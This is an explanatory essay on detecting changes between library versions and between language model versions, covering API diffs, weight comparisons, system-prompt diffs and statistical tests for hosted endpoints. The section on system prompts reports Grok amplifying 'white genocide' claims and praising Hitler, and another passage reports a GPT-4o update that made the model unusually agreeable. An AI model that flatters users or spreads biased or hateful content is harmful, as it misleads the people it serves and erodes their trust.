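A library's maintainers don't know everything that clients do with it, so it can help to run the clients' tests as well. *Client–Library Compatibility Testing with API Interaction Snapshots* (Monce, Degueule and colleagues, 2025) reviews several studies of how well this works. In one, Jayasuriya and colleagues took 8,086 Java packages whose tests passed and upgraded the libraries those packages used to the latest versions. Tests failed in only 2.3 percent of cases.

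That could mean that the upgrades were harmless or that the tests were weak. To distinguish between the two, Hejderup and Gousios planted faults in libraries, so they knew there was something to find. The tests of 262 Java projects caught 47 percent of the faults in libraries the projects used directly, and 35 percent of those in libraries they used only through other libraries.

Monce and colleagues illustrate the problem with a method from commons-text, a Java library for handling text. The method splits a string such as "apple,banana" and returns a list of the parts. Up to version 1.9, clients received a new list that they could edit. In version 1.10, a maintainer simplified the code, and the method began returning a fixed-size list. A client's test that checks for "apple" and "banana" passes on both versions, but the client will crash if another part of it tries to add "cherry" to the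 list.

The researchers built a tool called Gilesi to catch such changes. It runs the client's existing tests and, for every call from the client to the library, records the method, the object on which the client called it, the inputs and the result. It doesn't rely on the tests' own checks. Each test's recording is called a snapshot. After an upgrade, Gilesi runs the tests again and compares the new snapshots with the old ones. In the commons-text example, the list has the same contents but a different type, so Gilesi reports a change.

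Monce and colleagues tested Gilesi on two Java libraries and 27 clients of those libraries. They emptied one library method at a time, so that it did nothing except return a default value such as zero. They made 158 such changes to methods that the clients' tests reached. The tests alone detected 89 percent of the changes, and Gilesi detected 96 percent, including all those that the tests caught. The seven that Gilesi missed altered how the library read or wrote data elsewhere, which a record of calls and results doesn't show.

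The clients' tests did much better here than in the study by Hejderup and Gousios, probably because emptying a method is a drastic change. Gilesi's lead over the tests could be larger for subtle changes, but this experiment did not include any. No snapshot can cover a method that the client's tests never call.

### Searching for inputs that reveal a difference

A tool can also look for inputs that no test author thought of. CrossHair does this for Python functions. In CrossHair's *The Details*, the first example is a pair of functions that both appear to remove the item at position `i` from a list:

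```python
def cut1(a, i):
    a[i:i+1] = []

def cut2(a, i):
    a[:] = a[:i] + a[i+1:]
```

The two functions agree for non-negative positions, but Python also accepts negative ones, which count from the end of the list. For the list `[9, 0]` and position −1, `cut1` leaves the list unchanged, and `cut2` turns it into `[9, 9, 0]`. CrossHair finds this input by following the possible paths through both functions and using a solver to search for inputs that lead to different outcomes. A solver is a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions.

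When CrossHair finds a difference, the programmer can confirm it by running both functions on the input that produced it. When it finds none, it reports how many attempts it made and suggests a longer search. According to its documentation, finding no difference does not guarantee that the functions are equivalent, and the tool is unlikely to find differences in complex code. CrossHair also works only on code that always does the same thing given the same starting values.

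CompCheck, another tool that Monce and colleagues describe, looks for other people's code that uses a library in a similar way and adapts an existing test from it that reveals an incompatibility. Every incompatibility it reports comes with a test that demonstrates it, so there are no false alarms, but it can miss a break if the checks it generates are too weak.

### Comparing the code without running it

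Sembid, the tool that produced the figures for the 21 Java libraries, does not run any code. Zhang and colleagues first studied 180 behavioural breaks to see where they came from. In 86 percent of cases, the changed code was in an internal method rather than the one the client called. A tool that extended JDiff's comparison to the bodies of public methods would therefore still have missed most of these breaks.

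Sembid starts with API methods whose signatures are identical in both versions and follows their calls to look for groups of changed methods. For each group, it works backwards from the output to find the inputs, calculations and conditions that can affect that output. It builds a graph of these dependencies for each version and measures how much the two graphs differ. Moving a few lines into a separate method hardly changes the graph, so Sembid can ignore such an edit. If the graphs differ enough, Sembid checks whether the change can reach the output of the method that the client calls.

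On a benchmark of 671 API methods that the researchers assembled themselves, Sembid found 90 percent of the behavioural breaks, and 81 percent of its warnings were correct. It also found at least three times as many affected methods as unit tests did. These results are good for such a hard problem, but Sembid may miss a small edit with large consequences, such as a new constant in a formula, because it reports a break only if the graphs differ by enough.

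The idea of comparing more than the text of programs predates Sembid. Apiwattanapong, Orso and Harrold developed an unrelated tool, also called JDiff, that matches the parts of two versions of a Java program using a representation designed to capture how object-oriented code behaves.

### Finding the cause with a language model

Even when a test fails after an upgrade, the cause may be hard to find. Chen, Bi and colleagues describe a chatbot plug-in for coffee-shop polls whose developers upgraded a JavaScript library called lodash. In the old version, calling `_.sample()` with a list and the number 3 returned three random items. The new version ignores the number and returns one. Six of the plug-in's tests failed, but the error messages mentioned only the test file, not lodash.

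A programmer or an AI agent could look for the cause in the differences between the two versions of the library's code, but these had a median length of 115,866 lines across the 100 cases the researchers collected. Their tool, BBCFixer, narrows the search by running the failing test on both versions and recording each call to the library. It ranks the calls that returned different values and takes the top one as the probable cause. It then extracts the related lines from the code differences and passes them to a language model agent, which tries to repair the client.

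The researchers tried this with two inexpensive models, Qwen3-Coder and GLM-4.5-Air. Compared with the same agent working without this evidence, BBCFixer's average success rate was up to 17 percent higher, and it needed up to 27 percent fewer steps for each successful repair. The improvement came mainly from cases where BBCFixer had identified the right call. More capable models may need less help. BBCFixer can only start once a test has failed, so it would not have helped with the newsgroup script, which had no tests.

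### Fix or fault

All these methods can show that two versions behave differently, but someone still has to decide which behaviour is right. Software testers call this the oracle problem, where an oracle is any source of the correct result for a given input. In regression testing, the old version serves as the oracle. That works well if the developers meant to change nothing, but it makes every bug fix look like a fault. A regression test for the newsgroup script would have treated an accuracy of 0.05 as correct and rejected 0.82.

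CrossHair's documentation has an example of the same difficulty. The function `isack` returns true if a user types "y" or "yes" and false for anything else. The programmer extends it to accept capital letters and to raise an error if the input is neither a yes nor a no. CrossHair finds that "YES" used to return false and now returns true, and that a meaningless character used to return false and now causes an error. The programmer intended both changes, but the second could crash a client that relied on always getting true or false.

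Sembid tries to separate the two kinds of change automatically. Zhang and colleagues collected 393 bug fixes and looked for patterns, so that the tool could avoid reporting similar edits as breaks. In about 42 percent of the fixes, the developer had added a condition, usually to handle inputs that were never legitimate. In another 11 percent, the developer had changed a value the code assigned to its output. The researchers acknowledge that this second pattern also occurs in breaking changes, so the form of an edit doesn't always show whether it is a fix or a break.

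Chen, Bi and colleagues faced the oracle problem when they built the benchmark for BBCFixer. If a library's maintainers changed its behaviour on purpose, a client's old tests may reject a correct repair. They therefore included only cases with a reference repair, whose updated tests define how the client should behave after the upgrade. The information about what was correct had to come from people who knew what the software was for, through repairs taken from either the client's own maintainers or the library's migration guides.

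Sometimes even those people have not decided. The maintainers of pandas say in their versioning policy, which Montandon and colleagues quote, that whether something is a bug fix or a breaking change "is a judgement call". Lam and colleagues describe a case involving fontconfig, a library that Firefox uses to select fonts. A new version of fontconfig began to reject empty file names, which broke the display of fonts in Firefox. The documentation did not say whether empty names were allowed, so nobody could have looked up whether fontconfig or Firefox was at fault. Once the maintainers learned of the problem, they changed the code to accept empty names and added this to the documentation.

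## Comparing the declared parts of two model versions

A new version of a language model also has declared parts, and software can compare many of them without prompting either version. How much it can compare depends on what the developer releases. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Alibaba's Qwen, and the files for running them. Customers of a hosted model see only its interface and whatever else the provider publishes.

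A tool modelled on JDiff could read these parts:

| Part | Who can see it | How to compare it | What a difference shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model name | Everyone | Compare the provider's lists of models | A model is new or gone | Whether an old name still leads to the same model |
| Request and response schema (the fields each may contain) | Everyone | Compare fields and types | Which client code needs editing | What the model will write in the fields |
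| Parameters and their defaults | Everyone, if the provider documents them | Compare the documentation or send test requests | Which settings now fail or have a new default | How a new default affects answers |
| Context length (how many tokens the model can take in at once) | Everyone | Compare two numbers | How many tokens fit | How well the model uses a long text |
| Tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) | Users of open-weight models; others see token counts | Compare vocabularies, or count the tokens in one text | Changes in cost and capacity | Any effect on quality |
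| Chat template (the layout for turning messages into one text) | Users of open-weight models | Text diff | The layout rules changed | Whether answers change |
| Architecture file (number of layers and so on) | Users of open-weight models | Compare field by field | The model has a new size or design | What the model has learned |
| Weight files | Users of open-weight models | Compare hashes or subtract | Whether the numbers changed, and by how much | What the model will do differently |
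| System prompt | Its writer; everyone, if published | Text diff | Which instructions changed | How closely the model follows them |
| Tool definitions (functions outside the model that it can call, such as a web search) | Their writer; everyone, if published | Compare names, parameters and descriptions | Which actions are available | When the model will use them |
| Documentation | Everyone | Text diff | Changes the provider chose to describe | All other changes |

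### One function for almost everything

JDiff's reports are useful partly because a library divides its work among many methods, often thousands. If a maintainer removes a method called `translateToWelsh`, JDiff lists it, and a reader can guess from the name what clients have lost. A language model has no such method. Translating into Welsh, writing code and refusing to help a burglar all go through something like this:

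```java
public String answer(String conversation)
```

This declaration stays the same even if a new version is worse at Welsh. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) describes an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually agreeable. OpenAI withdrew the update within four days but called the model GPT-4o throughout.

Clients can require answers in a fixed format. For example, a shop might require a field called `refund` that contains either true or false. This prevents the model from answering with a paragraph of text, but if a new version approved twice as many refunds, its answers would still fit the format.

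### Changes that break clients

Structural changes to models are nevertheless common, and some stop clients from working. A client could force Claude Fable 5 to call a particular tool, but according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, the same request to Fable 5.2 returns error 400, the standard web code for an invalid request. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* rules out a custom `temperature` for GPT-6 Astra, as well as the parameters for obtaining log probabilities. Some tests for changed outputs need log probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gives to possible next tokens.

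A tool that compared only one general schema for each provider could miss such changes. OpenAI's rule about `temperature` doesn't apply when the reasoning effort, which sets how much the model reasons before answering, is `none`. GPT-6 Luna supports `none` and Astra does not, so `temperature` can be valid for Luna but invalid for Astra. The rules can also depend on where the client sends its request. Fable 5.2 accepts an older computer-use tool only on Amazon's Bedrock platform.

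To find undocumented rules, the tool would have to send test requests and record the errors. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports one rule found this way, by a monitoring program that requested a single token at a time. Between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC on 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models when requests came through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers. OpenAI's own API still accepted requests for one token.

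Renamed fields are easier to detect. In May 2026, Google replaced `outputs` with `steps` in its Interactions API, and it removed the old format on 8 June. A structural diff would have listed one removal and one addition, as JDiff does when it cannot match two methods.

Changes to tool definitions can also be a sign of new behaviour. In September 2026, Google released a new version of its Antigravity agent, which can write and edit code. The old version edited a file by calling `write_file(path, content)`, which rewrote the whole file. The new one calls `replace_file_content`, which takes the first and last line of the passage to replace. Clients that ran these tools on their own machines had 18 days to adapt before Google shut down the old version. A reader could tell from the definitions alone that the agent now makes smaller edits, but would have to test it to find out whether the edits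 are better.

A changed default may not cause an error. Claude Opus 5.5 has a default effort of medium and Fable 5.2 has a default of high, so a client that switches from Opus to Fable without setting the effort will get more reasoning. Anthropic warns that the request still succeeds and that only the cost, speed and results will differ. As with `gamma` in scikit-learn, a tool could report the new default but not its effect on a particular client.

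A parameter can stop working even though the model still accepts it. Schmalbach points out that Gemini 3.6 Flash accepts `temperature` and two related settings but ignores them. Google says that future model generations will return an error. Until then, a client that sets the temperature to 0 for more consistent answers will get no sign that the setting has no effect, and a comparison of accepted parameters will show no change.

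A model's name can disappear too. On 11 December 2026, OpenAI will shut down both `gpt-5` and its dated snapshot, `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. OpenAI's list of models has an optional `shutdown_date` field, so a program can check for such dates.

Google sometimes redirects a retired name instead. Since 8 October 2026, it has sent requests for `gemini-3.7-flash` to `gemini-3.8-flash`. Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* gives the newer model a score of 90.8 percent on Terminal-bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, compared with 81.6 percent for the older one. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, the score fell from 45.7 to 45.4 percent. Most clients probably benefit from the switch, but a redirect can turn a breaking change into a behavioural one, which some will miss. Google says a request for a retired model on its cloud platform typically returns a 404 error,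 which at least alerts the client's developer.

The replacement may also have a different interface. On 1 December, Google began sending requests for `gemini-2.5-pro` to `gemini-3.8-flash`, which no longer supports several of the older model's parameters. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a collection of Google's announcements, also lists a redirect with almost no structural difference. From 15 December, Google will redirect requests for Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon, which has the same schema, rate limits and price per token. But Carbon can use more tokens to reason about complex tasks, so those tasks may still cost more.

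Anthropic and OpenAI each offer instructions that let a coding agent update a client. The agent can change model names and remove unsupported parameters because these edits follow written rules. Both companies still advise customers to test the new model on their own tasks.

The migration guides also describe changes that no structural diff would find. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 usually follows an instruction to answer without reasoning, whereas Fable 5.2 still reasons at medium effort and above. OpenAI says Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask the user for clarification. Someone at each company had to observe the models' behavior to write these descriptions.

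### Tokenizers and chat templates

A new tokenizer can raise a customer's bill even if the price per token stays the same. *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, a post on the Devtalk forum, says that the tokenizer of Claude Opus 4.7 can produce up to 1.35 times as many tokens from the same input. A document that used to take 800,000 tokens could now take 1,080,000 and no longer fit into a context of one million. A comparison tool would have to count the tokens both versions produce from the same sample texts, because comparing only the stated context lengths would not reveal this change.

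Some tokenizer changes hardly matter. A model assigns a probability to each token's number, and the tokenizer translates the number into text. The study of log probabilities found a case on Chutes, a service that hosts open-weight models, where the tokens' text changed but their probabilities did not. The researchers suspect a superficial change to the tokenizer.

A model receives a conversation as one text, in which the chat template marks where each message begins and who wrote it. If an edit removes the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. A text diff would show this edit.

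But a text diff would also flag harmless edits. For the same study, the researchers fine-tuned several small models and edited most of their templates to label parts of the conversation, so that the training software could identify the assistant's words. These edits did not change the text that the models received.

### Weight files

Someone with both sets of weights has a complete record of what training changed. The quickest check is to compare the files' hashes. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a whole file, and changing a single weight produces a completely different string. If two files have the same hash, they are almost certainly identical. If the hashes differ, the developer may have changed one weight, trained a new model or saved the same weights in a different order.

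Subtraction gives more detail. If both versions have the same architecture, a program can subtract each old weight $w_i$ from the corresponding new weight $w'_i$ and combine the differences into a single distance:

$$d = \sqrt{\sum_i (w'_i - w_i)^2}$$

*Log Probability Tracking* reports this distance for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with about half a billion weights. The researchers fine-tuned it on real conversations, using one conversation for each training step, and compared two methods:

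| Training steps | Ordinary fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 16 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 256 | 3.5 × 10⁻³ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheaper form of fine-tuning. A model stores its weights in large tables called matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning can adjust every number in a matrix $W$, but LoRA leaves $W$ alone and learns a correction to add to it:

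$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, $B$ might have 1,000 rows and 8 columns, and $A$ might have 8 rows and 1,000 columns. The developer then trains 16,000 numbers instead of a million. The researchers used this width of 8 and applied LoRA to only some of the model's matrices. They attribute the shorter distances to the restriction on $BA$, which can approximate the change that ordinary fine-tuning would make but usually cannot reproduce it exactly.

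Multiplying $B$ by $A$ still gives a correction for every position in $W$, so subtraction could show a million changed numbers when the developer had trained only 16,000. A mathematician could recognise the pattern LoRA leaves in those numbers and learn from it how the developer had changed the model, but not what the training was for.

The distance doesn't show how much training took place either. One step of ordinary fine-tuning on one conversation moved the weights about as far as 256 steps of LoRA on 256 conversations. The researchers treat distance as a rough guide to how hard a change is to detect from a model's outputs.

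A large distance can even occur without any change in behaviour. Take a tiny network that computes

$$y = 2\max(0, x) + 5\max(0, -x)$$

A small network might have two internal units, with input weights of 1 and −1 and output weights of 2 and 5. Swapping the units changes the input weights to −1 and 1 and the output weights to 5 and 2. The distance between the two sets of weights is $\sqrt{4 + 4 + 9 + 9}$, or about 5.1, but the output $y$ is the same for every input $x$ because it is the sum of the same two terms in a different order. Units in larger networks can be rearranged in the same way. Working out what a difference in weights means requires methods that examine how the model uses them.

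### System prompts

Text diffs are most informative for system prompts, because people write these instructions in ordinary language. Suppose a shop's assistant has this edit to its prompt, where a minus marks the old line and a plus the new one:

```diff
- If you are unsure whether to give a refund, ask a manager.
+ If you are unsure whether to give a refund, approve it.
```

Anyone who reads the diff can predict that the shop will give more refunds, which nobody could do from a list of changed weights. But the diff does not show how often the model will be unsure, so the shop would have to test the new prompt to estimate the cost of the extra refunds.

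*Log Probability Tracking* mentions three incidents in 2025 in which xAI gave users of the social network X a version of Grok with a modified system prompt. xAI blamed two of them on unauthorized changes by employees and the third on a faulty update. In February, the prompt told Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In May, Grok brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. In July, it praised Hitler after an update restored old instructions, including one that encouraged it to offend people who were politically correct.

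A reviewer with a text diff would probably have stopped the February edit, since the new instruction's purpose was obvious from its wording. The July instructions would have been harder to judge. They clearly called for a blunter tone, but a reviewer might not have foreseen how extreme Grok's responses would become.

xAI began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub after the May incident, so outsiders could compare versions line by line. Anthropic has published the system prompts of its Claude apps since August 2024. These prompts don't apply to customers who use the API, because those customers write their own. Publication also did not prevent the July incident, and outsiders cannot confirm that a published prompt is the one in use.

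### What a pinned name promises

A customer who wants to avoid all these changes can pin a version, but providers promise different things. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says snapshots let customers lock in a version "so that performance and behavior remain consistent". Anthropic's promise is narrower and doesn't cover the systems around the model. If a pinned model starts to behave differently, Anthropic says a change in those systems is the most likely cause.

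As with Anthropic's model names, you can't always tell from an OpenAI name whether it is pinned. `gpt-6-astra` is the only entry in OpenAI's list of snapshots and aliases for that model, and OpenAI doesn't specify there whether it is a snapshot or an alias. `gpt-5.6` looks just as specific, but OpenAI describes it as an alias for `gpt-5.6-sol`. Even a name with a full version number can later lead to another model, as Google's redirects show.

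Customers also need time to replace a pinned version before it expires. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three months for specialised variants, but may give only two weeks for previews. It makes exceptions for safety and legal compliance. OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4.1, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027.

OpenAI's older interfaces offer something like a hash for hosted models, a string called `system_fingerprint` that identifies the configuration behind a response. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these strings between March and May 2026, using six model names and sending the same prompt with the same settings. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different fingerprints, even when it referred to a dated snapshot. A new fingerprint may reflect a change in the hardware or serving software rather than the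 weights, so a customer who treated every new fingerprint as a new version would get frequent false alarms.

The fingerprints were better at showing which model names referred to the same version. `gpt-4o` shared 121 of its 137 fingerprints with `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` and none with the other two GPT-4o snapshots. That fits OpenAI's documentation, in which `gpt-4o` pointed to the August version. OpenAI now describes the fingerprint field as deprecated and leaves it out of its newer Responses API.

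Ristea and Mavroudis propose a stronger check called cryptographic attestation. The provider would run the model in a protected part of the hardware, which would sign each response and link it to a record of the exact weights and settings. Customers could then verify that two responses came from the same configuration without seeing the weights. This would require suitable hardware, a lot of engineering and the provider's cooperation. Until providers offer it, customers who want to check a pinned version for themselves have to examine its outputs.

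## Testing whether a model's outputs have changed at all

Sending a hosted language model the same prompt twice and comparing the answers does not show whether the model has changed, because the software draws each token at random and the answers can differ anyway. Setting the temperature to 0, so that the software always takes the most likely token, does not remove all of the variation. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, ran one prompt 1,000 times through Qwen3-235B at this setting and got 80 different answers.

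### Why identical requests give different results

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can matter. In Java, `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001, and `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6. A language model does a huge number of such calculations for every token. If two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer continues from different text.

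The order of additions can change between identical requests because providers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the processor groups the additions. A customer's answer can therefore depend on how busy the service is. Willison (2025) quotes Thinking Machines' conclusion that this varying load is the main reason identical requests get different answers. Differences in hardware and software add more variation.

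Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried exact matching on two open-weight models, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They sent 100 prompts to several providers and ran the models on their own machines, always taking the most likely token. The providers' answers never matched the local ones exactly.

Log probabilities vary too. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* shows two weeks of readings from GPT-4.1 in August 2025, all with the single letter "x" as the prompt. Each token's log probability fluctuated around an average.

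A tester therefore has to compare distributions instead of single answers. Let $P(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the old version answers prompt $x$ with text $y$, and $Q(y \mid x)$ the same probability for the new version. The hypothesis to test, called the null hypothesis, is that nothing has changed:

$$P(y \mid x) = Q(y \mid x) \quad \text{for every prompt } x \text{ in the set and every answer } y$$

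The tester collects several answers from each version and runs a two-sample test. The test produces a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the versions do not differ (the null hypothesis). If the p-value is below a chosen level, often 5 percent, the tester concludes that the versions differ. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference.

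### A permutation test by hand

Suppose a tester reads the log probability of one token three times from each version:

- Old version: −1.00, −1.02, −0.98 (average −1.00)
- New version: −1.10, −1.12, −1.08 (average −1.10)

The averages differ by 0.10, and every old reading is higher than every new one. If the versions were identical, all 20 ways of dividing the six numbers into an "old" group and a "new" group of three would be equally likely. Swapping −1.00 and −1.10, for example, gives averages of about −1.03 and −1.07, which differ by only 0.03. Only the original split and the same split with the labels exchanged give a difference of 0.10, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.1.

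With three readings per version, the p-value cannot fall below 0.1, so it can never meet a 5 percent threshold, even when the two sets of readings separate completely. With four per version, the eight readings can be split into two equal groups in 70 ways, which gives a minimum p-value of 2/70, or 0.029. Five per version allow 252 splits and a minimum of 2/252, or 0.008. Ten allow 184,756 splits, so it is easier to have a program check a random selection of them.

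### Log probability tracking

*Log Probability Tracking* extends this test to many tokens at once:

1. The tester sends the prompt "x" to each version several times. Each request asks for one token of output and the log probabilities of the most likely candidates, of which providers return between 5 and 20.
2. A token may appear in one response's list of candidates but not in another's. The tester fills each gap with the lowest log probability in that response, since the missing value can't be higher.
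3. For each token $i$, the tester calculates the average log probability under the old version, $\bar a_i$, and under the new one, $\bar b_i$.
4. The test statistic $S$ is the average distance between these values over all $n$ tokens:

$$S = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lvert \bar a_i - \bar b_i \rvert$$

5. A permutation test on $S$ gives the p-value.

Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts weights throughout the model, which also shifts its answers to unrelated prompts. This is why a single token generated after the prompt "x" could reveal an update meant to improve, say, the code a model writes. The researchers tried longer prompts, but even one of 33 tokens did only slightly better than "x".

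Testing on "x" could still miss some changes. For example, a provider might shorten answers at busy times by making the model more likely to stop, which need not affect the first token.

### Comparing whole answers

The researchers also checked how many endpoints on OpenRouter (each being one provider's service for one model) return log probabilities. Only 23 percent of the endpoints they could reach did so. For the others, a tester needs a method that works on the output text.

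Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). They define the similarity $k$ of two answers as the number of positions at which both have the same token. For each prompt, the MMD is

$$\mathrm{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(y_P, y'_P)] + \mathbb{E}[k(y_Q, y'_Q)] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y_P, y_Q)]$$

The first term is the average similarity of two answers from the old version, the second is the average similarity of two answers from the new version, and the third compares an old answer with a new one. If both versions have the same distribution of answers, the three averages are equal and the MMD is 0.

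Suppose the old version answers "the cat sat" and "the cat slept", and the new one answers "a cat sat" and "a cat slept", with each word as one token. The two old answers agree in two positions, and so do the two new ones. An old and a new answer agree in 1.5 positions on average. The MMD is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1.5, or 1. The tester averages this figure over all the prompts and uses a permutation test to check whether the average is larger than chance would produce.

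An MMD of 0 doesn't prove that two distributions are equal, because the measure treats each position separately. If the old version outputs "red car" and "blue van" equally often, and the new one outputs "red van" and "blue car" equally often, the MMD is 0 even though the two versions never give the same answer. Gao and colleagues accept this weakness because more thorough measures need many more samples.

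"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" evaluates a statistical test on models' continuations of 25 Wikipedia snippets in five languages, with an average of ten answers per prompt. Some models had watermarks, slight biases in token choice that make their text identifiable later. Others were quantised, meaning their weights were stored with fewer bits to save memory. The test had a median power of 77.4 percent against these changes. It also detected that a model had been fine-tuned on code, although the prompts were unrelated to code.

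The same test can compare a provider's model with the published original. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's version as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. The researchers say that the company, which Liang co-founded, knew nothing of the results before publication.

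### Prompts with two nearly tied tokens

Whole answers are expensive to collect every hour. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) return to single tokens, but without using log probabilities. Their method, B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), uses prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost equally likely.

Suppose "Yes" and "The" both have a score of 10, and an update raises the score of "Yes" by 0.01. At temperature $T$, the new probability of "Yes" is

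$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.01/T}}$$

If a model gives "Yes" and another word equal scores for the first word of its answer, each has a 50 percent chance of being chosen. An update that raises the score of "Yes" by 0.01 increases its chance to 50.25 percent at a temperature of 1, and a tester would need hundreds of thousands of samples to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, the same update increases it to 99.995 percent, so a handful of samples would be enough. If the scores had been 10 for "Yes" and 8 for the other word to begin with, "Yes" would have come first practically every time at the low temperature, both before and after the update.

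Exact ties ought to be extremely rare, but models calculate with limited precision, so close scores often round to the same value. The noise from batching can also make nearly tied tokens alternate. B3IT finds and uses such prompts as follows:

1. The tester sends many very short prompts, three times each, at the lowest available temperature and keeps those that produce more than one first token.
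2. The tester sends five of these prompts 50 times each and records how often each token comes first.
3. At every later check, the tester sends each of the five prompts three more times and compares the frequencies.

The comparison uses the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new frequencies. If "Yes" and "The" each began half of the old responses and all three new responses begin with "Yes", the distance is (0.5 + 0.5)/2, or 0.5. An unchanged model would begin all three responses with the same token a quarter of the time, so this result on one prompt is weak evidence of a change. The chance of it happening on all five prompts is about 1 in 1,000.

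Chauvin and colleagues found suitable prompts for 78 percent of the 131 endpoints they searched. The method failed on two endpoints because the provider hid the model's reasoning, which comes before the visible answer, so the researchers could not see the first token.

### How small a change the tests can detect

*Log Probability Tracking* introduced the TinyChange benchmark to measure how sensitive such tests are. The researchers took five open-weight models with between 0.5 and 8 billion weights and made 58 variants of each. They fine-tuned some variants for 1 to 512 steps, and in others they removed a fraction of the weights or added random noise.

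In the table below, the AUC is the probability that comparing a model with an altered variant gives a higher test statistic than comparing it with itself. A useless test scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

| Method | Data for each comparison | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities after "x" | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | Accuracy on 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 | $332 |
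| Model Equality Testing | Answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

Log probability tracking may not be more accurate than the algebra questions, because their confidence intervals overlap widely, but its lower price is a clearer advantage. The costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices and one request per prompt per hour. At that rate, the ten samples for each side of a comparison would take ten hours to collect.

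Log probability tracking could reliably detect the removal of one weight in 1,024, while Model Equality Testing could do so only when half the weights were removed. The comparison puts Model Equality Testing at a disadvantage, because many TinyChange variants differ from the original far less than the models Gao and colleagues had used did.

Chauvin and colleagues later tested B3IT on an extended TinyChange with nine models, where it reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing, adapted to a temperature of 0, reached 0.61 at that cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. Largely the same group of researchers built the benchmark and the two methods that do best on it, so a test on somebody else's benchmark would be useful.

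### Changes at real providers

For the monitoring of 189 endpoints mentioned earlier, the researchers used log probability tracking. The 37 suspected changes affected 29 endpoints, at 7 of the 10 providers:

| Provider | Endpoints | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 14 | 9 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 18 | 6 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 4 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1 | 1.0 |
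| Nebius | 36 | 7 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 71 | 11 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 14 | 1 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. Providers can quantise these models or replace the software that runs them, so their outputs can be less stable than customers might expect of models with public weights. Open-weight models also made up most of the sample, so the figure of 34 partly reflects which endpoints the researchers watched.

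OpenAI's endpoints had no suspected changes in a combined 6.9 years of monitoring. At the average rate for all providers, there would have been about six. One of the endpoints was `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, for which Ristea and Mavroudis later counted 129 different system fingerprints in two months. Most of those fingerprints may therefore have reflected changes that barely affected outputs, although the two studies covered different periods. GPT-4o did show a suspected change on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

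The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

Chauvin and colleagues used B3IT to monitor 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One of them matched a public announcement. On 29 January 2026, Together AI began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many weights. This is good evidence that B3IT can detect real changes, but a replacement this large was easy to detect.

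### The price of avoiding false alarms

A test at the 5 percent level gives a false alarm in one in 20 comparisons when nothing has changed. A year has 8,760 hours, so hourly testing would produce about 438 false alarms per endpoint, or more than 80,000 across all 189.

The researchers therefore used a much stricter rule for monitoring. Every hour, they calculated $S$ for two adjacent windows of 24 readings. They counted a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An $S$ of 1.0 means that the log probabilities moved by 1 on average, which multiplies or divides a probability by about 2.7. The difference of 0.10 in the worked example would not have raised an alarm.

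This rule makes the 37 suspected changes more credible, but it also makes the method much less sensitive than it was on TinyChange. The monitoring may therefore have missed many smaller changes by the providers.

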